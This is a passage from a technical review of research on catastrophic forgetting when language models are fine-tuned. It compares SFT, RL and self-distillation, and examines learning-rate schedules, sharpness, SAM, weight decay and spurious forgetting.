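Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that the price is often close to zero. They repeated the tool-use experiment from the self-distillation study with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and changed only the learning rate and batch size of SFT:

| Method | Learning rate | Batch size | Tool use | Average of six older abilities |
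|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | | 41.24% | 64.97% |
| SFT | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.35% | 54.26% |
| SFT | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16 | 66.32% | 63.54% |
| SDFT | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | 64 | 67.35% | 64.39% |

The gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more of the older abilities. A developer who chose settings by the tool-use score would have picked the more damaging run because of that one question.

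They also reran two of the experiments of Chen and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B. In one, gentler settings gave better results on both counts:

| New task | Method | Gain on new task | Change in older abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | SFT, original settings | +9.34 | −33.00 |
| MMLU | SFT, gentler settings | +12.13 | +0.55 |
| MMLU | RL | +11.95 | −1.22 |
| IFEval | SFT, original settings | +22.56 | −25.92 |
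| IFEval | SFT, gentler settings | +18.16 | −1.60 |
| IFEval | RL | +21.39 | −1.97 |

It is unclear what learning rate the original experiments used. Chen and colleagues' paper gives $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for this model, which is no higher than the gentler rates in the reruns. Joshi and colleagues used the rate in the released training script, $5 \times 10^{-5}$, and saw similarly severe forgetting, so the figure in Chen and colleagues' paper may be a mistake.

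The MMLU reruns also show that adding up learning rates, as in the earlier comparison of long and short runs, can be a poor guide to forgetting when batch sizes differ. The gentler run used a fifth of the learning rate and an eighth of the batch size (16 instead of 128), so it took eight times as many steps and its learning rates added up to 1.6 times the damaging run's total. Yet it lost nothing on average. Many small steps seem to do less harm than a few large ones, perhaps because their errors partly cancel out or because later steps can correct earlier ones.

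Gentler settings didn't close the gap between SFT and RL in every case. With Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, SFT lost 2.7 points instead of 24.0 and gained 6.2 instead of 4.3, but RL lost only 0.1 and gained 8.7.

Poor settings also can't easily explain the results in *RL's Razor*. Its SFT runs included a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ with a batch size of 16, the combination that worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use, and the paper compared each method's best trade-offs. Model size may account for some of the disagreement, since one study used 3 billion parameters and the other used 7 billion. The gap between RL and SFT in *RL's Razor* was also widest for mathematics, which Joshi and colleagues didn't use as a new task.

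### Choosing settings for gain and retention

Joshi and colleagues propose two rules for choosing settings. Let $\Delta_L$ be the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_R$ the change in average accuracy on the older abilities, so that forgetting makes $\Delta_R$ negative. The joint-utility rule picks the settings with the highest sum:

$$U = \Delta_L + \Delta_R$$

The forgetting-limit rule picks the highest gain among the settings that lose no more than a fixed amount $\epsilon$:

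$$\max \Delta_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad -\Delta_R \le \epsilon$$

They applied these rules to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry, tool use and questions from the American bar exam, and measured retention on nine other kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests. When they chose SFT settings for chemistry alone, the model gained 36.8 points on chemistry and lost 8.5 on the retention tasks, for a utility of 28.3. With settings chosen by the joint-utility rule, it gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, for a utility of 33.2.

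SDFT also depended on well-chosen settings. When the researchers chose its bar-exam settings for the new task alone, it gained only 0.1 points more on that task than with settings chosen for joint utility, and it lost another 3.1 points on its older abilities. It tolerated a wider range of learning rates, however, before the losses became severe.

With well-chosen settings, SFT and SDFT were close on chemistry and tool use but not on the bar exam. There, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 under the joint-utility rule, while SDFT gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The forgetting-limit rule gave a larger difference:

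| New task | SFT gain, at most 2 points lost | SDFT gain, at most 2 points lost | SFT gain, at most 3 points lost | SDFT gain, at most 3 points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | 25.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 18.5 |

On the bar exam, no setting in the sweep let SFT learn much without forgetting. This is the study's best evidence that, at least for some tasks, on-policy training has an advantage that tuning SFT's settings can't provide.

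Joint utility is simple, but its weights are arbitrary. It counts one point on the new task as much as one point on the average of nine older abilities, so a developer who maximizes it would accept a 9-point fall in one ability for just over 1 point of gain on the new task. When the new task was the bar exam, the SFT settings with the best utility lowered the mathematics score from 72.3% to 52.9% and the instruction-following score from 73.3% to 50.4%. A developer who needs those abilities would do better to set a separate limit on how far each can fall.

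Joshi and colleagues looked for ways to avoid measuring nine abilities for every run. Three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choices as all nine. They also looked for warning signs during training, but neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights moved separated the damaging runs from the harmless ones. They didn't list KL divergence from the base model among the signs, although *RL's Razor* makes it the obvious one to try.

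### When a lower learning rate made things worse

If high learning rates caused the damage, lowering the rate should reduce it. Ren and colleagues found the opposite in short training. They compared two learning rates for Qwen3-14B on their long mathematics solutions:

| Run | AIME 2024 (ID) | Programming (OOD) | Broad knowledge (OOD) | Following instructions (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
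| $5 \times 10^{-5}$, one epoch | 44.3% | 42.2% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$, one epoch | 28.7% | 34.4% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| $1 \times 10^{-5}$, two epochs | 39.0% | 38.2% | 69.4% | 41.6% |

After one epoch, the model trained at the lower rate scored 7.8 to 15.6 points below the one trained at the higher rate on every benchmark in the table. Its instruction-following score fell by almost 24 points, compared with about 10 at the higher rate, and a 24-point fall is far too large to be noise from a test of this size.

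Training length is probably part of the reason. With a batch size of 256, one epoch took only 80 steps. Accuracy in these runs first dips and then recovers, so the lower rate may have left the model in the dip for longer. A second epoch brought programming and broad knowledge back above the base model's level, which fits this explanation, but instruction following barely improved. Joshi and colleagues used batches of 16 with their low rates, which would have given Ren and colleagues' model 1,280 steps per epoch. Another of Ren and colleagues' runs suggests that more steps would help. At the higher rate, reducing the batch size from 256 to 32 for a single epoch raised instruction following from 54.3% to 59.8% and programming from 42.2% to 45.4%.

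The starting models differed too. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned models that already followed instructions and could answer questions in the required format. A small change to such a model preserves most of what the tests measure. Ren and colleagues started from a base model that had to learn a new way of answering, and a small change could disrupt its old way before the new one worked.

Longer answers make this worse. A tool request or a bar-exam answer with a short explanation is fairly easy to imitate. Ren and colleagues' solutions ran to as many as 16,384 tokens, and a model that has learned to reason at length but not to reach a conclusion can fail questions it used to answer briefly. Their experiment differs from the tool-use and bar-exam experiments in the number of steps, the starting model and the answer length, so it can't separate these explanations. Training an instruction-following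 version of Qwen3-14B on the same long solutions would show how much the starting model matters.

These results contradict the simple advice to lower the learning rate, but they fit the broader claim that settings determine much of the loss. Both of Joshi and colleagues' rules would have excluded the one-epoch run at the lower rate, because the run at the higher rate gained more and lost less.

### How both views could be right

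Off-policy data and a high learning rate may combine to lower out-of-distribution accuracy. When a model trains on a token to which it assigned probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size $1 - p$. The size is 0.05 for a token assigned 95% probability and 0.99 for one assigned 1%. Answers from another writer usually contain more low-probability tokens than the model's own answers, and the learning rate determines how far each of these tokens moves the model's weights.

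If so, reducing the influence of surprising tokens should also reduce forgetting. *Clipping Low-Probability Tokens in SFT Yields a Generalizable Initialization for RL* reports that limiting the updates from these tokens reduced out-of-distribution forgetting by 11.54% compared with ordinary SFT. It also kept the model's internal representations closer to those it had before fine-tuning.

Gentler settings may therefore work by keeping the KL divergence small. In that case, *RL's Razor* would be right about what predicts forgetting, and Joshi and colleagues would be right that a developer can control forgetting without on-policy data. But if SFT continues until the model fully matches the training data, the model will give the same answers and have the same divergence on the new task at any learning rate. A lower rate could then help only by reducing side effects on other tasks.

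The two views predict different effects from enlarging the fine-tuning set. If off-policy data are the problem, more examples from the same writer would move the model further towards that writer's habits, but by less and less as the model came to match them. If the settings are the problem, a learning rate that does little harm on 1,000 examples may do a lot on 100,000, and a developer should retune it whenever the dataset grows. None of the comparisons of on-policy and off-policy data described here varied the number of examples, so they can't show which prediction is right.

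Comparing models with equal divergence would separate the two views. Researchers could train one base model on the same questions with on-policy data and with an expert's answers, each at several learning rates and batch sizes, and save many checkpoints. They could then pick out checkpoints with the same KL divergence per token and the same accuracy on the new task, and compare their older abilities:

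| Result at equal divergence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All checkpoints lose about the same | Data and settings matter only through the divergence |
| Checkpoints trained on the expert's answers lose more | Off-policy data do additional harm |
| Checkpoints trained at high rates lose more, with either kind of data | The settings do additional harm |

The digit experiment in *RL's Razor* came close to the first result. Two arbitrary ways of labelling the digits gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but both fell on the same curve when forgetting was plotted against divergence. Chen and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU are some evidence against it, since the model with the higher divergence forgot less, but the two models hadn't learned the task equally well.

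Finding suitable pairs of language models could be difficult. On-policy training usually reaches a given accuracy with less divergence from the base model, so on-policy and off-policy runs may overlap only at low accuracy, where neither has forgotten much. Researchers could widen the overlap by building off-policy datasets at different distances from the base model, for example by choosing among several correct expert answers according to their probability under the base model.

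## Whether the cause is the number of pretraining tokens or the learning-rate decay

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the checkpoint trained on the most text has often also had the most decay. This was true of the OLMo-1B checkpoint that did worse after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues attribute the damage to the number of tokens, and Rofin and colleagues mainly to the decay. If the decay is the cause, developers can keep training on more text and change the schedule, but if the number of tokens is, they have to choose between a better base model and one that fine-tuning damages less.

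### Distance and curvature

Both explanations involve sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights move a little. Let $\theta$ be the base model's weights and $\Delta$ the change that fine-tuning makes to them. For small changes, the pretraining loss afterwards is approximately

$$L(\theta + \Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^\top \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta$$

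The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of the loss, which describe how the slope changes from place to place. After long pretraining the slope itself is close to zero, so Watts and colleagues drop the middle term. They then split the last term into a distance and a curvature:

$$F \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert^2\, \kappa, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\Delta^\top H \Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert^2}$$

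As before, $F$ is the rise in pretraining loss. $\kappa$, the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, replaces the sensitivity $S$ in the earlier approximation.

Suppose a base model has a curvature of 10 and fine-tuning moves its weights a distance of 0.2. The loss rises by half the curvature times the squared distance of 0.04, which is 0.2. A second base model has a curvature of 20, but gentler fine-tuning moves its weights only about 0.14, for a squared distance of 0.02. Its loss also rises by 0.2, because the halved squared distance cancels the doubled curvature. A sharper model therefore doesn't necessarily forget more, and two models that forget equally may differ a lot in sharpness.

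How much the loss rises also depends on the direction in which the weights move. Suppose a model has only two weights, with a curvature of 100 along one and 1 along the other. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. Rofin and colleagues define sharpness as the largest curvature, which is 100 here. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum of the curvatures along all the weights, which is 101. Watts and colleagues measure the curvature along the path of fine-tuning, which could be anything from 1 to 100. Only this last number belongs in the formula, and it depends on the fine-tuning run as well as the base model.

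Watts and colleagues compared the formula with the actual loss of 60-million-parameter models after fine-tuning on StarCoder, a collection of computer code. The formula usually predicted more forgetting than occurred, and the error grew with the fine-tuning learning rate and the number of pretraining tokens. Springer and colleagues had found the opposite error, with losses well above the quadratic estimate. The formula helps explain why one model forgets more than another, but its predictions are unreliable when fine-tuning moves the weights far.

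### How decay could make a model sharper

The argument for decay starts from a limit on how sharp a model can get at a given learning rate. Consider a single weight with the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}s\theta^2$, where $s$ is the sharpness. Its gradient is $s\theta$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = (1 - \eta s)\,\theta_{\text{old}}$$

The weight gets closer to the minimum at zero only if the sharpness $s$ is below $2/\eta$. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.1, the limit is 20. At a sharpness of 15, each step overshoots the minimum but leaves the weight half as far away. At a sharpness of 25, each step leaves the weight 1.5 times as far away, so it diverges.

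Earlier experiments with ordinary gradient descent found that networks grow sharper during training until their sharpness reaches about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then stays near that value. Lowering the learning rate by a factor of ten makes this limit ten times higher, so the model can settle in a sharp region that larger steps would have pushed it out of. Rofin and colleagues note that there is no definitive proof that language models behave this way. Language models are trained with noisy gradients, usually in one pass over the text, and the gradient is rescaled for each weight. A higher limit also allows a sharper model but doesn't guarantee one.

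To check, Rofin and colleagues estimated the sharpness of saved checkpoints from five language models. Finding the largest curvature of a large model's loss takes too much computation, so they added a little random noise to the weights and measured how much the next-token predictions changed. In a 14-million-parameter model, where they could also compute the largest curvature directly, the two measures rose and fell together.

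The most informative models were SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Apertus, with 8 billion. Their developers used a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowers it only at the end. In both models, sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and rose steeply when the decay began. SmolLM3's learning rate was still constant after 3.8 million steps, so training on a very large number of tokens had not made the model noticeably sharper by this measure.

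Rofin and colleagues then took checkpoints from different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each for 500 steps at the same set of learning rates. At high fine-tuning rates, SmolLM3's drop in accuracy on general benchmarks increased sharply at the point in pretraining where its developers had begun to lower the learning rate.

However, developers often change the data at the same point. OLMo 2's developers, for example, switched to a more carefully selected mixture for the last phase of training. The timing alone therefore doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the decay and how much from the different text.

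A direct test failed to reproduce the rise in sharpness. Rofin and colleagues trained two copies of the SmolLM3 checkpoint from step 3.8 million for 2,000 more steps. One kept a constant learning rate, and the other lowered it to zero over the last 1,000 steps. The two copies had similar sharpness throughout, and it seemed to fall slightly in both. The researchers suspect that the run was too short or that their substitute web text disturbed it. It is plausible that the run was too short, since the decay covered only about 2 billion tokens. They call their overall evidence convincing but say that they "technically cannot claim causality" between decay and sharpness.

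Yano and colleagues provide better evidence because they pretrained the models themselves. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same text for the same number of tokens and changed only the learning-rate schedule. The models whose learning rate decayed ended up two to three times as sharp as the one whose rate stayed constant. When the rate decayed only at the end of training, sharpness rose then. Decay therefore probably does sharpen models, whatever went wrong in the short SmolLM3 run.

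### Why a sharper model's features drift more

Sharpness explains why the same change in the weights does more damage, but Rofin and colleagues also found that the learning rate changes what a model learns in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each on the preferred answers in Anthropic-HH. Among runs with the same training loss, those with higher learning rates scored lower on general benchmarks, so they had lost more of their old abilities while fitting the new data equally well.

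To see what had changed inside, the researchers measured feature drift. At a chosen layer, they recorded the internal activations of the base model and of its fine-tuned version. For each model they found the $k$ directions in which the activations varied most, and then calculated the average angle between the two sets of directions:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i\!\left(Q_{\text{base}}\, Q_{\text{tuned}}^\top\right)$$

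The rows of each matrix $Q$ are the main directions, and the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the product measure how well the two sets line up. If a single direction turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$, the singular value is 0.8 and the drift is 0.64 radians, or 37 degrees. At equal training loss, higher learning rates produced more drift. In one of the models, Gemma 3, drift rose almost exactly in step with a separate measure based on sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split activations into more interpretable features.

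Rofin and colleagues trace this to the shape of the loss along a single gradient step. Doubling the step roughly doubles the drift, but it less than doubles the improvement in the loss, because the slope flattens as the step approaches the minimum. Suppose that a step of size $\alpha$ causes a drift of $\alpha$ and lowers the loss by $\alpha - \alpha^2/2$:

| Step size | Loss removed per step | Steps to remove 1.5 | Total drift |
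|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |

The larger steps finish sooner but cause 50% more drift. A sharper starting model has a similar effect. If the loss curves 1.5 times as strongly, a step of 0.5 lowers it by only 0.3125, so the drift per unit of improvement rises from 1.33 to 1.6. In the experiments, moving to a later, sharper checkpoint had the same effect on these curves as raising the learning rate.

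This account explains why a fine-tuning learning rate that suits one checkpoint can be too high for a later one. It is less informative about performance on the new task, because Rofin and colleagues matched models by their loss on the training examples, and two models with equal training loss may not respond equally well to new instructions. The pattern was also weaker on another instruction dataset, Tülu 3, where accuracy fell quickly at the start and then changed little.

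### More tokens with a complete decay

In Springer and colleagues' experiments with small models, longer pretraining runs produced models that were easier to damage, even though every run lowered its learning rate to zero. If decay were the whole explanation, these models should have been equally fragile.

The sweep by Qi and colleagues is a larger test. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 to 320 billion tokens, each with a complete schedule that started from the same peak learning rate and ended at a tenth of it. Every model then went through the same continued pretraining and fine-tuning on mathematics. The base-model column below gives average accuracy on six benchmarks before the continued pretraining, and the other columns give results after fine-tuning:

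| Pretraining tokens | Base model | ID, one attempt | OOD, one attempt | OOD, majority of 16 | OOD, any of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 51.9% | 12.1% | 25.4% | 24.6% | 55.7% |
| 160 billion | 52.3% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 25.6% | 55.3% |
| 320 billion | 52.5% | 14.1% | 25.3% | 24.8% | 54.4% |

Doubling the pretraining tokens from 160 to 320 billion raised single-attempt out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy by 1.5 points. It lowered OOD accuracy by less than a point on each of the other two measures, which score the majority answer and whether any of 16 answers is correct. In-distribution (ID) accuracy rose on all three measures. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on 320 billion tokens again had slightly higher single-attempt OOD accuracy, but the declines on the other two measures were larger, from 31.6% to 29.9% for the majority answer and from 64.9% to 62.6%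 for any of 16.

On a question with two possible answers, a model that guesses at random will almost certainly be right at least once in 16 attempts, so a fall in the "any of 16" measure could mean that the model had become more consistent rather than less able. Together, the results are weak evidence that extra tokens do harm after a full decay. They also stop at about 320 tokens per parameter, far short of OLMo-1B's ratio.

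Watts and colleagues went further, to 3,200 tokens per parameter, by pretraining 60-million-parameter models on 12 to 192 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model with many settings. The models became steadily more fragile as the number of pretraining tokens grew. Beyond some point, better base models had a worse pretraining loss after fine-tuning on code, music and mathematics texts, even at the best settings for a given amount of learning. Curvature along the fine-tuning path also rose with the token count.

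But the number of tokens was not the only thing that changed. The researchers chose the peak learning rate that gave the best base model, and for longer runs that rate was lower:

| Pretraining tokens | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|
| 12 billion | 0.001 |
| 24 billion | 0.001 |
| 48 billion | 0.0006 |
| 96 billion | 0.0006 |
| 192 billion | 0.0003 |

In a separate experiment by the same researchers, lowering the peak learning rate while keeping the number of tokens fixed made a 60-million-parameter model more fragile. Part of the trend from 12 to 192 billion tokens may therefore come from the falling peak rate. Comparing 12 with 24 billion tokens, or 48 with 96 billion, avoids this problem, but each pair covers only one doubling of the token count.

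Long and short runs aren't equivalent even when both start from the same peak learning rate and decay it completely. Many developers use a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate falls along a smooth curve for nearly the whole run. If it falls to zero, the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is 2.5 billion tokens in a 12-billion-token run and 39 billion in a 192-billion-token run. If a model keeps getting sharper for as long as the rate is low, the longer run will produce the sharper model even if the earlier tokens did no harm.

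This could also explain why Qi and colleagues found so little. All their models had the same last phase, in which the learning rate rose back to its peak and then decayed over 50 billion tokens. Any difference in sharpness left by the original pretraining may have mostly disappeared by the end of that phase.

### Changing sharpness without changing the number of tokens

Watts and colleagues tried three ways of producing a flatter base model from the same amount of text. The most direct was sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

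$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho} L(\theta + \epsilon)$$

The number $\rho$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Each training step moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest and calculates the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. Where the loss curves sharply, the gradient at the displaced point is larger, so training tends to move away from sharp regions. The method takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training because it calculates two gradients per step.

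They pretrained 60-million-parameter models on 192 billion tokens with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on StarCoder to the same fine-tuning loss. The pretraining loss rose by about 0.5 in the ordinary model and by about 0.1 in the SAM model, which is 80% less forgetting. These increases correspond to rises in perplexity of 65% and 11%. The benefit of SAM was smallest when fine-tuning on Tülu 3, possibly because its instructions are closer to the web text used in pretraining.

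The researchers compared checkpoints with the same base-model loss to test whether SAM helped only by slowing pretraining down, which would make the model behave like one trained on fewer tokens. The SAM models still forgot less, so flatness provides a benefit that stopping early doesn't.

The other two methods change only the learning rate. For 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens, a peak rate of 0.0003 gave the best base model, but every higher rate tested, up to 0.003, gave a better learning-forgetting frontier. Similarly, decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but decaying it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best frontier. Both schedules ended at a tenth of the peak rate, so the length of the decay mattered, not only the final rate.

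In these experiments, fragility varied a lot among models pretrained on the same number of tokens, so the number of tokens can't be the only cause. It may still have an effect. The advantage of SAM over ordinary training grew between 12 and 192 billion tokens, which suggests that controlling sharpness matters more as pretraining gets longer.

Watts and colleagues used SAM only at the end of pretraining so that they could test it on a larger model without doubling the pretraining compute. They trained OLMo-2-1B, which had already seen 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion while its learning rate fell to zero. When the model was then fine-tuned on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, its benchmark scores dropped 31% less than they did after the same phase without SAM. The drop was 22% smaller with another mathematics dataset and 35% smaller with Tülu 3, but no smaller with MusicPile,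 a collection of texts about music.

The extra phase contained only about 1.2% of the model's total tokens. Evidently, a short change at the end of training can reduce a base model's fragility even after trillions of tokens. This fits the learning-rate decay explanation well, but it doesn't show how fragile the model would have been after fewer tokens.

Watts and colleagues also tested quantization, which rounds each weight to save memory. Storing the weights in 4 bits lowered the ordinary model's average score from 43.2 to 38.9, and the SAM model's from 42.9 to 40.6. Rounding doesn't train the model on anything new, so competition between old and new tasks can't explain these drops. About four-fifths of SAM's 1.7-point advantage after quantization comes from a single benchmark of grade-school mathematics, where it scored 35.2 and the ordinary model scored 21.6. On most of the other benchmarks,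 the two models scored within about a point of each other.

### Leaving out the decay

If decay makes a model harder to fine-tune, leaving it out should give a better final model. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters using a constant rate and three kinds of decaying schedule. They fine-tuned every model on instructions, choosing the best from a wide range of fine-tuning rates for each. They then averaged scores on benchmarks such as following instructions, general knowledge and avoiding common falsehoods. In this table, a positive number in the last column means that the model without decay beat the best model with decay:

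| Model | Pretraining | Extra loss of the base model without decay | Advantage after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Standard length | 0.071 | 0.3 points |
| 8 billion | Standard length | 0.127 | 1.1 points |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.7 points |
| 1 billion | Standard length, then a phase on selected data | 0.062 | 0.8 points |
| 8 billion | Standard length, then a phase on selected data | 0.102 | 1.1 points |
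| 1 billion | 2 trillion tokens, then a phase on selected data | 0.055 | 1.4 points |

The model without decay was worse before fine-tuning and better afterwards in all six comparisons. Its advantages are small, and a difference of 0.3 points could easily be noise. But each comparison is with the best of several models trained with decay, which favours decay, so the consistency of the results is fairly persuasive.

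The connection to sharpness is less certain. Among the 1-billion-parameter models at the standard length, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.71. With only seven models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The scores also combine how well a model learned the new task with how much old knowledge it kept, so the advantage may not come entirely from reduced forgetting.

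Qi and colleagues found that models with little learning-rate decay did worse. They compared two models pretrained on 40 billion tokens, one whose learning rate had fully decayed and one taken from a 160-billion-token run while its learning rate was still about 94% of its peak. Before fine-tuning, the two had almost the same benchmark average, 49.4% and 49.1%. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the decayed model solved 18.0% of the easiest test problems in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with only 9.4% for the other model.

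The fine-tuning learning rate may explain the disagreement. Qi and colleagues used a single low rate, $10^{-5}$, for both models. A low rate does little damage to a sharp model, so sharpness would have hardly hurt the decayed model, while the undecayed one may have needed a higher rate to match it. Yano and colleagues tuned the rate for each model. Their tests were also broader than the mathematics problems, which measured how well a model had learned its fine-tuning task. A developer can't assume that leaving out the decay will help with every task and setting.

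### Weight decay

Weight decay has a similar name but is a different setting. At each step it pulls every weight slightly towards zero:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta'_t - \eta_t \lambda \theta_t$$

Here $\theta'_t$ is the result of the ordinary gradient step and $\lambda$ is the strength of the pull, which developers commonly set to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of $\lambda$ and fine-tuned them on twelve tasks, including medical questions, reading comprehension and safety training. On the six reasoning tasks, a value of 1.0 gave the best average results for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. For a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, the best value was 0.3.

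That longer-trained model had a base loss of 2.609 at the usual strength and 2.621 at 0.3, but the 0.3 version did noticeably better after fine-tuning. The version at 1.0 also did better after fine-tuning than the one at the usual strength, even though its base loss was higher, at 2.706.

Han and colleagues measured how well the models learned the task they were fine-tuned on, but didn't test how much they forgot. A model that adapts easily to new data might also lose old abilities easily. Their results therefore don't show whether the number of pretraining tokens or the learning-rate decay causes the forgetting.

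The results suggest two possible explanations other than sharpness. With stronger weight decay, simple classifiers could predict the topic or sentiment of a text more accurately from the model's internal activations, and the model fitted its pretraining text less closely relative to held-out text. Either difference might make a new task easier to learn, but the experiments don't show which one matters.

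### An experiment that could separate tokens from decay

The number of pretraining tokens and learning-rate decay probably interact. SmolLM3 and Apertus were trained on a great deal of text at a constant learning rate without becoming noticeably sharper. When the rate does decay, longer pretraining seems to make the result worse. In Yano and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models, the advantage of leaving out decay grew from 0.3 to 0.7 points as pretraining lengthened to 2 trillion tokens, and from 0.8 to 1.4 points with the extra phase. These changes are too small to be conclusive, but they are consistent with more tokens making decay more harmful.

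A crossed experiment would vary the two separately. Researchers could pretrain one model at a constant learning rate and save copies after 50, 200 and 800 billion tokens. From each copy they would then train three versions on the same mixture of text:

- one with a constant rate for another 10 billion tokens
- one with a rate that falls to zero over 10 billion tokens
- one with a rate that falls to zero over a fifth as many tokens as the copy had already seen

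After 50 billion tokens the two kinds of decay are the same length. After 800 billion, one lasts 10 billion tokens and the other 160 billion, so comparing them would show whether time at a low learning rate matters. The researchers would fine-tune every version at many learning rates and compare the frontiers:

| Result | Likely cause of the damage |
|---|---|
| Longer pretraining increases damage equally with and without decay | Tokens |
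| Decay increases damage by the same amount at every token count | Decay |
| Longer pretraining increases damage only, or mainly, in models with decay of either length | Tokens and decay together |
| Longer pretraining increases damage only when the decay also gets longer | Time at a low learning rate |

Yano and colleagues use a similar design with two pretraining lengths, but in their main results they compare learning-rate schedules within each length and don't separate forgetting from learning. Fine-tuning each model on nested datasets would also show how the results depend on the amount of fine-tuning data.

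The experiment can use small models. A 60-million-parameter model reaches 2,500 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to get worse, after 150 billion tokens. Watts and colleagues have already trained models of that size for longer, so the experiment is feasible at this scale, and researchers could repeat it with several random seeds.

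## Whether a lower score means a lost ability

The explanations so far treat a lower out-of-distribution (OOD) score as damage to the model. But a lower score only shows that a scoring program accepted fewer of the model's answers. To conclude that the model has lost an ability, researchers have to make four further assumptions:

- The model can no longer give the right answers, rather than just failing to give them to these prompts.
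- The scoring program rejected answers because they were wrong, not because of how the model wrote them.
- The test represents the ability in general.
- The base model's score came from the ability, not from having seen the questions in pretraining.

### When the model infers a different task

A prompt rarely says exactly what to do, so a model has to infer the task. The probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a sum over possible tasks $t$:

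$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_t p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

Fine-tuning can lower a score by making the model less likely to treat a prompt as the intended task or by making it worse at that task. Suppose a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word. The base model treats this as a translation task 90% of the time, and when it does, it gives the right word 80% of the time, so it scores 72%. After fine-tuning on customer-service conversations, it treats the prompt as a translation task only 20% of the time. Its score drops to 16%, although it still gives the right word 80% of the time when it translates.

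Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, proposed that much forgetting works this way. To test this, they changed prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data while still requiring the same ability. Fine-tuning data is mostly English, so they translated the prompts into other languages, which recovered some of the lost performance. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) supports this account in models fine-tuned on several tasks in a row. It attributes forgetting mainly to inputs activating the wrong task inside the model, rather than to training overwriting what the model had learned for each task.

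### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" to mean a drop in performance that leaves the underlying knowledge intact. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then on questions about the same 100,000, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 of the final stage's 62,500 steps, the model's accuracy on questions about the original 100,000 fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

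The researchers then took copies of the model at many checkpoints, retrained each copy for one epoch on half of the original questions, and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and copies from the end of the run scored 96%. Without retraining, accuracy had recovered only to about 20%. The retraining data didn't contain the test answers, and a model can't work out one invented person's birthday from another's, so most of the facts were still in the model.

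A second experiment had more dramatic results but is weaker evidence that the ability survived fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples lowered its safety score from 100% to 0%, and then training it on ten refusals of harmful requests raised the score to about 99%. Refusing is a simple behaviour, so ten examples might have taught it even to a model without safety training.

Some forgetting reverses without retraining on old data. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people. The answers for group A came from one list and those for group B from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's list. Recall of A's facts collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined.

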